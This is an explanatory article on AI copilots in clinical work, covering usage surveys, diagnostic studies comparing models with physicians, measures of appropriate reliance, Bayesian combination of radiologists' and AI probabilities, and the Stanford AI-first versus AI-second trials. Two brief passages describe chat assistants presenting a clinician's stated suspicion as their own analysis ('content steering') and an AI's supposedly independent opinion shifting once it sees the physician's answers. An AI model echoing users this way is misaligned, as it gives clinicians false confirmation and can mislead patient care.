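# AI copilots in clinical work: independent judgement, appropriate trust and accountability

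## What clinical AI copilots are, and what it means to rely on one well

A clinical copilot is an AI system that offers suggestions, warnings or drafts to a licensed clinician, who makes or approves the decision. Copilots range from programs that outline a suspicious spot on an X-ray to assistants built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in answer to a typed question. Each does work that the clinician would once have done. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer and "final filter". It also warns that people do not always review AI output well or consistently.

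### Kinds of copilot

Detection aids mark spots on images, and the clinician looks at each one and decides whether it matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence of benefit is strongest for these aids. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44% less reading work. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma (a benign growth that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients when software flagged growths during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without it. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer.

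Chat assistants answer questions, propose diagnoses and treatments, and often cite the literature. OpenEvidence is the most widely used specialised assistant in the United States. OpenAI offers a free competitor, ChatGPT for Clinicians, which does not connect to the patient record, so it depends on what the clinician thinks to type or paste in (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*). Some hospitals are connecting chat assistants to patient records. Mount Sinai in New York, for example, announced in March 2026 that it would put OpenEvidence inside its record system (Exame, *OpenEvidence*, 2026).

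Background checkers run without a request and warn when something in the record looks wrong, such as when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their usefulness depends on how reliable these warnings are. Sánchez cites an independent test in which a sepsis model already used in hospitals had an "area under the curve" of 0.63. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who develops sepsis and one who does not, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

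Drafting tools write visit notes, discharge instructions, care plans and replies to patients. The clinician edits the text and signs off, which means formally approving a note, order or plan and taking responsibility for it.

The timing of a copilot's output may affect the clinician's thinking more than the type of software does. A checker's warning usually comes after the clinician has formed a plan, whereas a draft comes before, and a busy clinician may then never form a plan of their own. Clinicians can use chat assistants before or after forming a plan, and the question they type often already includes what they suspect.

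### How many clinicians use them

Published figures for physicians' use of AI vary with what the surveyors count. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February, has a headline figure of 81%, which includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The share who said they use at least one is 72%, up from 48% in 2024. Most of this use is for paperwork and reading. 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and only 17% to help with diagnosis. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that Doximity, a professional network, surveyed its own members and put use at 63% in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April. Doximity's highest figure for any single specialty was 64%, which is hard to reconcile with an overall 63%, so the overall figure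 is best treated as approximate.

Usage logs give a firmer picture of one product. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 followed OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026, as its monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, and that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence. The surgeons' figure suggests that clinicians turn to the tool most readily on subjects they know least about, where they are also least able to notice a wrong answer.

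### What the models do alone

In the best-known comparison with doctors, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series, from 2024, on written cases and on real emergency department records from a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training) each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. In the final version, published in *Science* in April 2026 with 76 patients, the model had the correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The gap was smaller when more was known about the patient. In the earlier version, with 79 patients,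 the model reached 79.7% by admission, against 75.9% and 68.4% for the two physicians.

Newer models have had a less careful test. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) ran 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish, in which each respondent had to ask questions before deciding. The top diagnosis was right in 78.7% of cases for Kimi K3, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight physicians averaged 57.0%. Doctorina, a rival product whose maker produced the study, came first with 82.0%. A looser measure also accepted diagnoses from each case's reference list of alternatives. On that measure, the physicians scored 85.0%, ahead of both GPT-5.6 Sol (82.0%) and Gemini (78.7%). So some of the models' lead comes from choosing better among plausible diagnoses, and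 the physicians were completely wrong less often than the main figure suggests.

Diagnosis is also only part of the work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since revised with 2026 models, scored whole management plans for 100 cases adapted from generalists' real requests for specialist advice. Following a model's plan exactly carried the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test the model never proposed. Whether specialised clinical tools do better than general models seems to depend on the task. They did better in this study, but a *Nature Medicine* comparison in June 2026 found the reverse on questions of medical knowledge and real queries from doctors. Exame reports that a published reply has since disputed how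 widely that result applies.

The physician who writes as allenlimd accepts, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that the emergency-department experiment was well built, but doubts that the model's very large lead on five written management cases reflects better medicine. This doubt has some basis, because the physicians' scores on those cases came from an earlier study and checklist scoring favours whoever writes everything down. Wu and colleagues concede that their own automated grader often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the *Science* study, told Narang (2026) that the result holds up on real clinical data but does not mean "that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Another senior author, Arjun Manrai, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did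 better than doctors* (2026) that the findings do not support replacing doctors. Even on a cautious reading, though, a clinician who disagrees with a current model about a written case can no longer assume that the model is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a clinician's expectation that a copilot's advice is good, and reliance is what the clinician does with that advice. Clinicians often rely on a copilot more or less than they trust it. A tired doctor may distrust a draft and sign it anyway, and a doctor who thinks highly of a chat assistant may never open it. Surveys mostly measure trust, although patients are affected by reliance.

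Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure this by recording the clinician's answer before and after the advice, then sorting the cases by whether the first answer and the advice were each correct. The numbers below are invented.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Clinician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
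| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| All cases | | 200 | 150 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the clinician switched to the AI's answer when the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. This happened in 30 of 50 cases, so RAIR is 60%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the clinician kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. This happened in 10 of 20 cases, so RSR is 50%.

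Neither measure alone shows whether a clinician relies on a copilot well. Someone who copies every output has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who ignores every output has the reverse.

Accuracy in the example rises from 130 cases in 200 (65%) to 150 (75%). The gain is the number of errors put right minus the number of right answers lost:

(RAIR × 50) − ((1 − RSR) × 20) = 30 − 10 = 20 cases

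Ten patients got a worse answer because of the AI, which the average doesn't show. If the clinician had given up all 20 of those right answers, accuracy would still have risen, to 70%. As long as the AI is right in most disagreements, average accuracy can rise even when clinicians change many right answers to wrong ones, and a better model allows for more of these harmful changes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where 46 physicians answered questions about diseases with and without an LLM's help. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. The count also ignores severity, so a missed heart attack and a correctly named rash cancel out.

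Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It lowers RSR, and AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload make it more likely. Complacency, a related problem, is poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a diagnostic agent helped physicians correct their initial errors but also brought a risk of automation bias.

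However, a low RSR does not prove automation bias. In the invented example, the AI is right in 50 of the 70 cases where only one party is right. A clinician who couldn't tell which 50 would do best by always deferring, and would score 80%, the same as the AI alone. The clinician in the example exercised some judgement and scored 75%. Complementarity means that the two together beat the better of them alone, which here requires a score above 80%. Perfect choice between the two answers would give 90%. To score above 80%, the clinician needs some way to tell good suggestions from bad ones in each case.

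Under-reliance, giving good advice too little weight, is the opposite failure and may be just as common. Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians write plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Plans improved when AI was available. Yet some physicians never used it, those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges, and many sound suggestions appeared in the chat but never reached the plan. Assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of the assistant's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have outscored both the assisted physicians and the models alone. That calculation probably overstates the benefit, because a scoring scheme in which most severe errors are omissions tends to reward longer plans.

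RAIR and RSR also require a record of the clinician's first answer, which is rarely kept in ordinary practice, and they leave out cases where the clinician and the AI agree. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, found that the tool reinforced clinical decisions more often than it altered them. This is welcome if the decision is sound, but agreement can do harm when the clinician and the AI are both wrong, because it gives the clinician a reason to stop looking.

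### What independent judgement is for

Independent judgement is a clinician's ability to reach and justify a view of the case that does not merely repeat the AI's output. The usual argument for it, that somebody has to catch the AI's errors, is weaker than it sounds for written cases. All five AI systems that Nkansah and colleagues tested missed the main diagnosis in eight of the 150 consultations, and in seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case missed it too. Another model was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong. Wu and colleagues also found that a strong model could reduce harmful errors by reviewing the work of models from other companies. A second AI might therefore do much of the clinician's checking if the job were only to catch errors in a text.

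But a written case contains only what somebody wrote down. The *Science* study worked from text, and EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that current systems still handle imaging and bedside assessment poorly. A clinician may know that the patient looks much sicker than yesterday, cannot afford the drug, or would refuse the operation. Such facts could let the clinician recognise when advice that is good on paper is wrong for this patient. Sánchez lists drawing out a patient's circumstances and wishes as a strength of human reasoning, though as a hypothesis that nobody has tested in a direct comparison.

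Clinicians also owe patients reasons for the treatment they recommend. A patient who asks why she should take one drug rather than another needs an answer that fits her case and holds up under follow-up questions. A clinician who has only read out the AI's conclusion cannot give one, even if the conclusion is correct.

### Who has to answer

Accountability means having to explain a decision and answer for it to those entitled to ask, such as the patient, the hospital or a licensing board. Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly, which a clinician takes on when accepting a patient and confirms by signing. Legal liability means the law can make a person or organisation pay for harm or face another penalty.

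The three can fall on different people. A junior doctor, for example, may have to explain a decision for which the hospital pays. Sánchez argues that an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for unassisted reasoning, while AI spreads accountability across developers, the organisations that install the system and its users. In practice, clinicians still bear much of that accountability. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models cannot reliably flag uncertain outputs. In the AMA survey, clear liability rules for errors were among physicians' top regulatory priorities.

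Three questions therefore apply to any copilot. The first is how it affects the clinician's thinking, both in the case at hand and over the years. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes health leaders who disagree about the long-term effect. The second is how it affects trust, and whether reliance rises and falls with the quality of the advice. The third is who is accountable when a decision turns out badly.

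## Radiologists given an AI's probabilities: how two opinions should be combined

A clinician who has read an X-ray and then sees an AI's estimate has two opinions about the same patient. Probability theory gives a rule for how far the second should move the first. An experiment with 227 radiologists measured how far the AI's estimates moved their opinions in practice, and investigated why seeing a good AI's estimates did not make them more accurate on average.

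### The rule

Bayes' rule is simplest when written with odds. A 10% chance of disease means odds of 1 to 9, or one sick patient for every nine healthy ones.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the combined evidence

The prior odds are the odds of disease before anyone has given an opinion, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if they do not.

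In this example, 10% of patients have a disease. The clinician correctly answers "disease" for 80% of sick patients (a sensitivity of 0.8) and "no disease" for 80% of healthy ones (a specificity of 0.8). A sick patient is therefore four times as likely as a healthy one to be given the answer "disease", which is a likelihood ratio of four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The AI has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.85, so its likelihood ratio is six (0.9 ÷ 0.15). The probability of disease would be 31% based on the clinician's answer of "disease" alone, and 40% based on the same answer from the AI alone.

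Now suppose both answer "disease". If their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to misjudge a healthy patient whom the clinician has misjudged than any other healthy patient, and the same is true for sick patients. The two ratios then multiply to 24, so the odds of disease become 24 to 9, or a probability of about 73%.

At the other extreme, the AI repeats the clinician's answer, and so has the clinician's error rates instead of its own. Its answer adds no information, so the likelihood ratio stays at four and the probability stays at 31%.

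Most real pairs fall in between. Suppose the clinician and the AI agree on "disease" for 78% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about only 3% of the healthy (0.2 × 0.15), so this pair shares many false alarms. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 7.8 (0.78 ÷ 0.10), which gives a probability of disease of about 46%. Once the clinician has answered "disease", the same answer from the AI multiplies the odds by only 1.95, although alone it would multiply them by six. A clinician who treated the agreement as independent confirmation would estimate the probability at 73% instead of 46%.

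### Why errors overlap

Clinicians and AI often make the same mistakes because they work from the same material. A faint shadow is hard for both to detect, and neither can take account of a symptom that nobody recorded. The overlap can be worse with a chat assistant if the clinician's question names a suspected disease. In content steering, the AI presents that suspicion as its own analysis, so its agreement may add little independent support for the diagnosis.

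Sometimes clinicians miss every case that the model misses, so their answers cannot improve on the model's. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a group of intermediate physicians and a group of senior ones on 40 cases, and counts a group as right when more than half of its members were. Before the physicians had any help, the model was right in 36 cases, the seniors in 23 and the intermediates in 16. Both groups were wrong in the four cases that the model missed. Always choosing correctly between the seniors' majority answer and the model's would therefore have given 36 right answers, the same as the model alone. Individual physicians may have been right in some of those four cases, since the group count reflects only the majority.

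### What a confidence figure can and can't tell a clinician

Many copilots display a probability. These probabilities are calibrated if they match actual outcomes, so that about 70% of the cases given 70% turn out to have the disease. A program that gave every patient in the worked example a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Conversely, a program with a high area under the curve (AUC) ranks patients well, but its percentages may all be too high.

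A probability that is calibrated at one hospital can be wrong at another where the disease is more or less common. Suppose the AI in the example displays "40%" whenever it detects the disease, which is right where 10% of patients are sick. If it can tell sick patients from healthy ones equally well elsewhere, the same finding means a probability of about 11% in a screening clinic where 2% are sick, and 72% where 30% are sick. A hospital can then correct the figure by multiplying the AI's odds by the hospital's own prior odds (2 to 98 in the screening clinic) and dividing by the original prior odds (10 to 90). But the AI's ability to tell patients apart often does change, since a screening clinic may see earlier and fainter disease, so a hospital has to check the figures against its own patients.

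An AI's probability can be right on average and still be wrong for a particular patient. For example, an image-reading AI might give 100 patients a 30% chance of being sick, and 30 of them are. The AI is calibrated for this group. But suppose half of the patients have had a cough for weeks, and 25 of those 50 are sick, compared with 5 of the other 50. The right figure is then 50% for a patient with the cough and 10% for one without it. A clinician who knows whether the patient has the cough should move away from the AI's 30%, and can do so without distrusting the AI.

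How much an error in the probability matters depends on the decision. If a false alarm is half as bad as a missed disease, a follow-up scan is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds one in three. Both 46% and 73% exceed that, so double-counting doesn't change the clinician's decision. The error would matter much more before a risky operation, where the surgeon might want to be 60% sure. There, 73% would justify operating and 46% would not.

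### The experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited most of their 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and had no access to the history.

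For each possible finding, the radiologist set a probability on a slider and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs ("airspace opacity") and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. To see how the AI changed individual readings, the researchers had 68 of the radiologists read the same X-rays with and without it. Of these, 33 waited at least two weeks before reading the same patient's X-rays again. The other 35 always read first without the AI and then with it.

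Most chest findings have no definitive test, so an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history.

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's probability with CheXpert's reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had information that CheXpert lacked, although the gain from adding it was modest.

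The radiologists did not achieve even that gain themselves. When they saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their figures and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history did help, cutting the average distance between their probabilities and the experts' verdict by 4.0%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's probability was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped those who had been unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Someone who follows the rule can give a weak signal little weight, so extra information should never make them less accurate on average.

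### Two departures from Bayes' rule

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to their answers:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The radiologist gives weight b to the AI and weight d to their own reading, including the prior. Someone who follows Bayes' rule sets both b and d to 1 and uses the AI's likelihood ratio *given what they have already seen*. In the worked example that ratio was 1.95, but someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's reading and their own would use 6.

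The researchers compared three versions of the formula. In the version that fitted best, radiologists ignored the overlap, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. So they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, a form of under-reliance ("automation neglect" in the paper). They also wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray.

Putting these weights into the worked example shows when the errors matter. The table covers 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, and uses the pair whose errors overlap. The last column is only an illustration, because the weights come from chest X-rays and the patients are invented.

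| Clinician's answer | AI's answer | Sick | Healthy | Correct probability | Estimate with the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Disease | 78 | 90 | 46% | 44% |
| No disease | Disease | 12 | 45 | 21% | 6% |
| Disease | No disease | 2 | 90 | 2% | 22% |
| No disease | No disease | 8 | 675 | 1% | 2% |

When the clinician and the AI both answer "disease", giving the AI too little weight nearly makes up for counting the shared evidence twice. When they disagree, which is when a second opinion should be most useful, the clinician stays far too close to their own first view.

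Under-reliance alone could not have made the radiologists worse. A person who gives the AI too little weight moves their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes as a result changes for the better. Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity, and for one image a radiologist estimates a 60% chance of an opacity and the AI estimates 30%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% is evidence for an opacity because it is three times the usual rate. But if the AI typically gives 70% to images that a radiologist finds this suspicious, 30% is surprisingly low. The radiologist should then lower their estimate from 60%, but one who ignores the overlap would raise it.

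Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's evidence pointed one way if the radiologist ignored the overlap and the other way if the radiologist allowed for it. In those readings, seeing the AI's probabilities increased the distance between radiologists' assessments and the experts' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average distance was 0.22. In another 25.1%, radiologists who ignored the overlap still moved in the right direction and not too far. In these, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the distance by 0.095.

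Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only one of the errors. In the worked example, a clinician who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap would be more accurate when disagreeing with the AI but much less accurate when agreeing with it, estimating 73% when the correct figure is 46%.

### How far the result can be trusted

The experts' verdict is also an opinion, and the AI may give middling probabilities for the patients on whom experts differ. Agarwal and colleagues checked this with several other standards, including one limited to cases where the five experts' average was clearly on one side, and found the same pattern. It also held after they corrected for radiologists whose own probabilities were badly calibrated. Cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI's was near zero,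 which suggests that fear of being sued did not make them unwilling to rule anything out.

A more serious doubt is that the radiologists had little practice with the AI. They saw 50 example cases with its output before they started, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Radiologists who used one system for a year, and found out afterwards which of its warnings had been right, might learn where it overlaps with their own judgement, but the experiment did not test this. The AI is also old. The trial's public registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), lists January to May 2022 as the dates of one part of the work.

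Radiologists also varied widely, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. They are hard to identify in advance. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, who found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. If that finding holds up, feedback on a clinician's own past readings may be as useful as training on the AI.

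### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining their own opinions with the AI's, a hospital could instead divide the cases between the radiologists and the AI. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. A program learns from past cases which new cases the AI should decide and which it should pass to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out such a rule for airspace opacity. For each level of the AI's probability, they estimated how costly the errors would be if the AI decided alone, if a radiologist decided alone, and if a radiologist decided with the AI's figure in view. They added $10 for the radiologist's time wherever one was involved, then chose the cheapest option:

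cost of an option = (dollar cost of a missed diagnosis × expected errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

Errors here are measured in missed diagnoses, and a false alarm counts as about half a missed diagnosis. The researchers inferred this weighting from the radiologists' own decisions.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's probability. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases between radiologists and the AI reduced errors and saved $4.90 a case in radiologists' time.

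The earlier results support dividing cases between the AI and the radiologist. When the AI's probability is close to zero, seeing it helps the radiologist, but the AI alone is even more accurate. When the probability is in the middle, the radiologist is better than the AI and does best without seeing its figure. This leaves few cases that are best handled by a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. However, that conclusion depends on the errors radiologists make when combining the AI's probability with their own judgement. If they followed Bayes' rule, the same calculation would assign many more cases to a radiologist and the AI together once a missed diagnosis costs more than $100.

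The usual reply is that the clinician has information the model lacks. An opacity on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes infection more likely, and without one the radiologist has to consider cancer more seriously. The experiment supports this reply up to a point, since the patient's history improved radiologists' accuracy and the AI's probabilities did not. This shows that the radiologist's information is valuable, but not that the radiologist should be the one to combine it with the AI's. A formula could do that, and the researchers' formula did better than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists might then distort their answers, for example by overstating a suspicion they expected the formula to discount.

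The reply is stronger against the dividing rule, because the rule uses only the AI's probability. If the AI gives a patient 3%, the case never reaches a radiologist, even if the notes mention that she has been coughing up blood. A hospital could let the treating doctor send any patient to a radiologist regardless of the AI's probability, which would keep most of the savings and let the radiologist consider such facts. It would also have to recheck the rule whenever its mix of patients changed, because a 3% cut-off depends on the AI's probabilities being well calibrated for those patients.

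The calculation also considers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist looking for an opacity may notice a broken rib. Radiologists who know that the AI has already taken the easy cases may also read the rest differently. The argument for dividing the work between AI and radiologists is strongest for narrow, common questions where the AI can often rule a finding out. It is much weaker for a patient who arrives with three complaints and no clear question. Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that their conclusion applies to generative AI.

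### What other experiments have found

The radiologists' failure to beat the AI is typical. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, most of which used older AI that did not generate text. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23, so the pairs fell short of complementarity. According to epocrates' summary, pairing helped when the humans were better than the model and hurt when the model was better.

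That second pattern suits the radiologists' behaviour, because a person who is better than the AI loses little by giving it little weight. When the AI is better, a person who does this loses most of what it offers.

Studies of clinicians using language models now also find gains, though smaller ones. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that a model's help improved diagnosis by 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted physician does better than about 58% of unassisted ones. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes two meta-analyses from 2026 in which assisted clinicians beat unassisted ones on average on several measures of diagnosis, but results varied widely, and journals may be publishing successes more readily than failures.

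Results vary widely between trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians working on difficult kidney cases had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. MedPage Today (2026) reports a rheumatology trial in which Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, saved physicians time but barely changed their accuracy. The large gain in the kidney trial is probably due partly to the model being much more accurate than the clinicians, since even a clinician who gives good advice a quarter of its proper weight will improve if the advice is much better than their own first answer. The control group also had no other resources to consult.

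The newest and largest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI in all fields. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. That shortfall is no smaller than the one an earlier analysis found with older systems, although the two analyses share almost no studies. Some of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because picking the better of two noisy averages after the fact tends to overstate how good the better one is.

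Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. For example, a clinician might take the history and examine the patient while the AI lists diagnoses to consider. With the radiologists, by contrast, each whole case went to either the radiologist or the AI. The finding about dividing tasks comes from comparing separate experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is worth testing in future trials but doesn't prove that dividing tasks works.

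In medicine, the question is whether clinicians should see the AI's output while they are still thinking or only after they have committed to an answer. According to HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies found larger gains in accuracy when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and teams seldom achieved complementarity. The larger gains don't show that clinicians judged independently, because a clinician who immediately adopts a good AI's answer will also score well.

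Much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Few experiments of any kind also measure how the AI performs alone; 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* did. A hospital that reads a typical trial can therefore learn whether a copilot improves its clinicians' answers, but not whether clinicians using the copilot do better than the copilot alone.

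## The Stanford diagnosis trials: who gives the first opinion

A clinician can ask a chat assistant for its opinion before or after forming their own. Researchers at Stanford and several partner hospitals compared the two orders in a randomised trial. They expected the order to affect the physicians, but it also affected the AI. Its opinion was meant to be independent, but it changed when the AI was given the physician's answers.

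### The 2024 trial

A disappointing result led to this comparison. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal references, such as Google or the medical site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

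For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers out of 19 without knowing who had written them. The list and the evidence were worth 15 points, the next steps two and the final diagnosis only two, so the overall score mostly measures how well someone argues for a list of possibilities.

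The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The estimate of that gap is imprecise (the interval runs from 2 to 30 points) because it is based on three runs of six cases. Even so, the half of the physicians who had GPT-4 gained almost nothing from a tool that scored much higher than they did.

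Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain this. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in using the chatbot and could use it however they liked. The marking may also explain some of it, because it gave credit for evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model readily writes out and a physician short of time may not.

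### Two workflows

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same six cases and marking scheme with 70 physicians: 39 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 31 attendings. The researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a diagnostic collaborator and offer five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. The physicians had to give only three of each, and the longer lists were meant to broaden their thinking. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one of two workflows.

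In the AI-first workflow, with 27 physicians:

1. The physician pasted the whole case into the chat.
2. The AI gave its diagnoses, its evidence and its next steps.
3. The physician wrote their answers with the AI's opinion in view. They could ask it more questions, or ask it to compare their reasoning with its own, but did not have to.

In the AI-second workflow, with 43 physicians:

1. The physician wrote a full set of answers using conventional resources.
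2. The physician pasted the case and those answers into the chat.
3. The AI gave its own analysis, which its instructions told it to complete before considering the physician's.
4. The AI wrote a synthesis that set out where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, with comments on each.
5. The physician could discuss the case further, then kept or revised each answer.

For example, if the physician suspected pneumonia and the AI suggested a clot in the lung, the synthesis would include the disagreement and list the findings that did and did not fit each diagnosis.

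### What the scores show

Physicians averaged 85% in the AI-first workflow and 82% in the AI-second workflow, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two workflows could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, which are the answers that would most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group led by 8.9 percentage points, or about a third of a point out of four. This result is only suggestive, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and its confidence interval runs from 1 to 16 points.

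The 75% is the AI-second group's score on their first answers, before they saw anything from the AI, not the score of a separate randomised group. The comparison with the AI-first group is still between physicians randomly assigned to different workflows. But the AI-second group's 7-point gain compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's output. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the case again, and no group took a second look without the AI. The physicians may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming, though this effect was probably not large, since those answers scored about as well as the control group's in 2024.

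The AI probably accounts for most of the gain. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases. Eight of those rose from zero to full marks, which a second look alone would seldom achieve. The score fell in 12 cases, by one point in 11 of them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians also rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

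Neither group beat the AI alone, so the trial did not show complementarity. The preprint gives the AI's score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. Either figure may be slightly low, because the graders counted only the first three of the seven next steps it suggested, and nobody had told it to put the best ones first.

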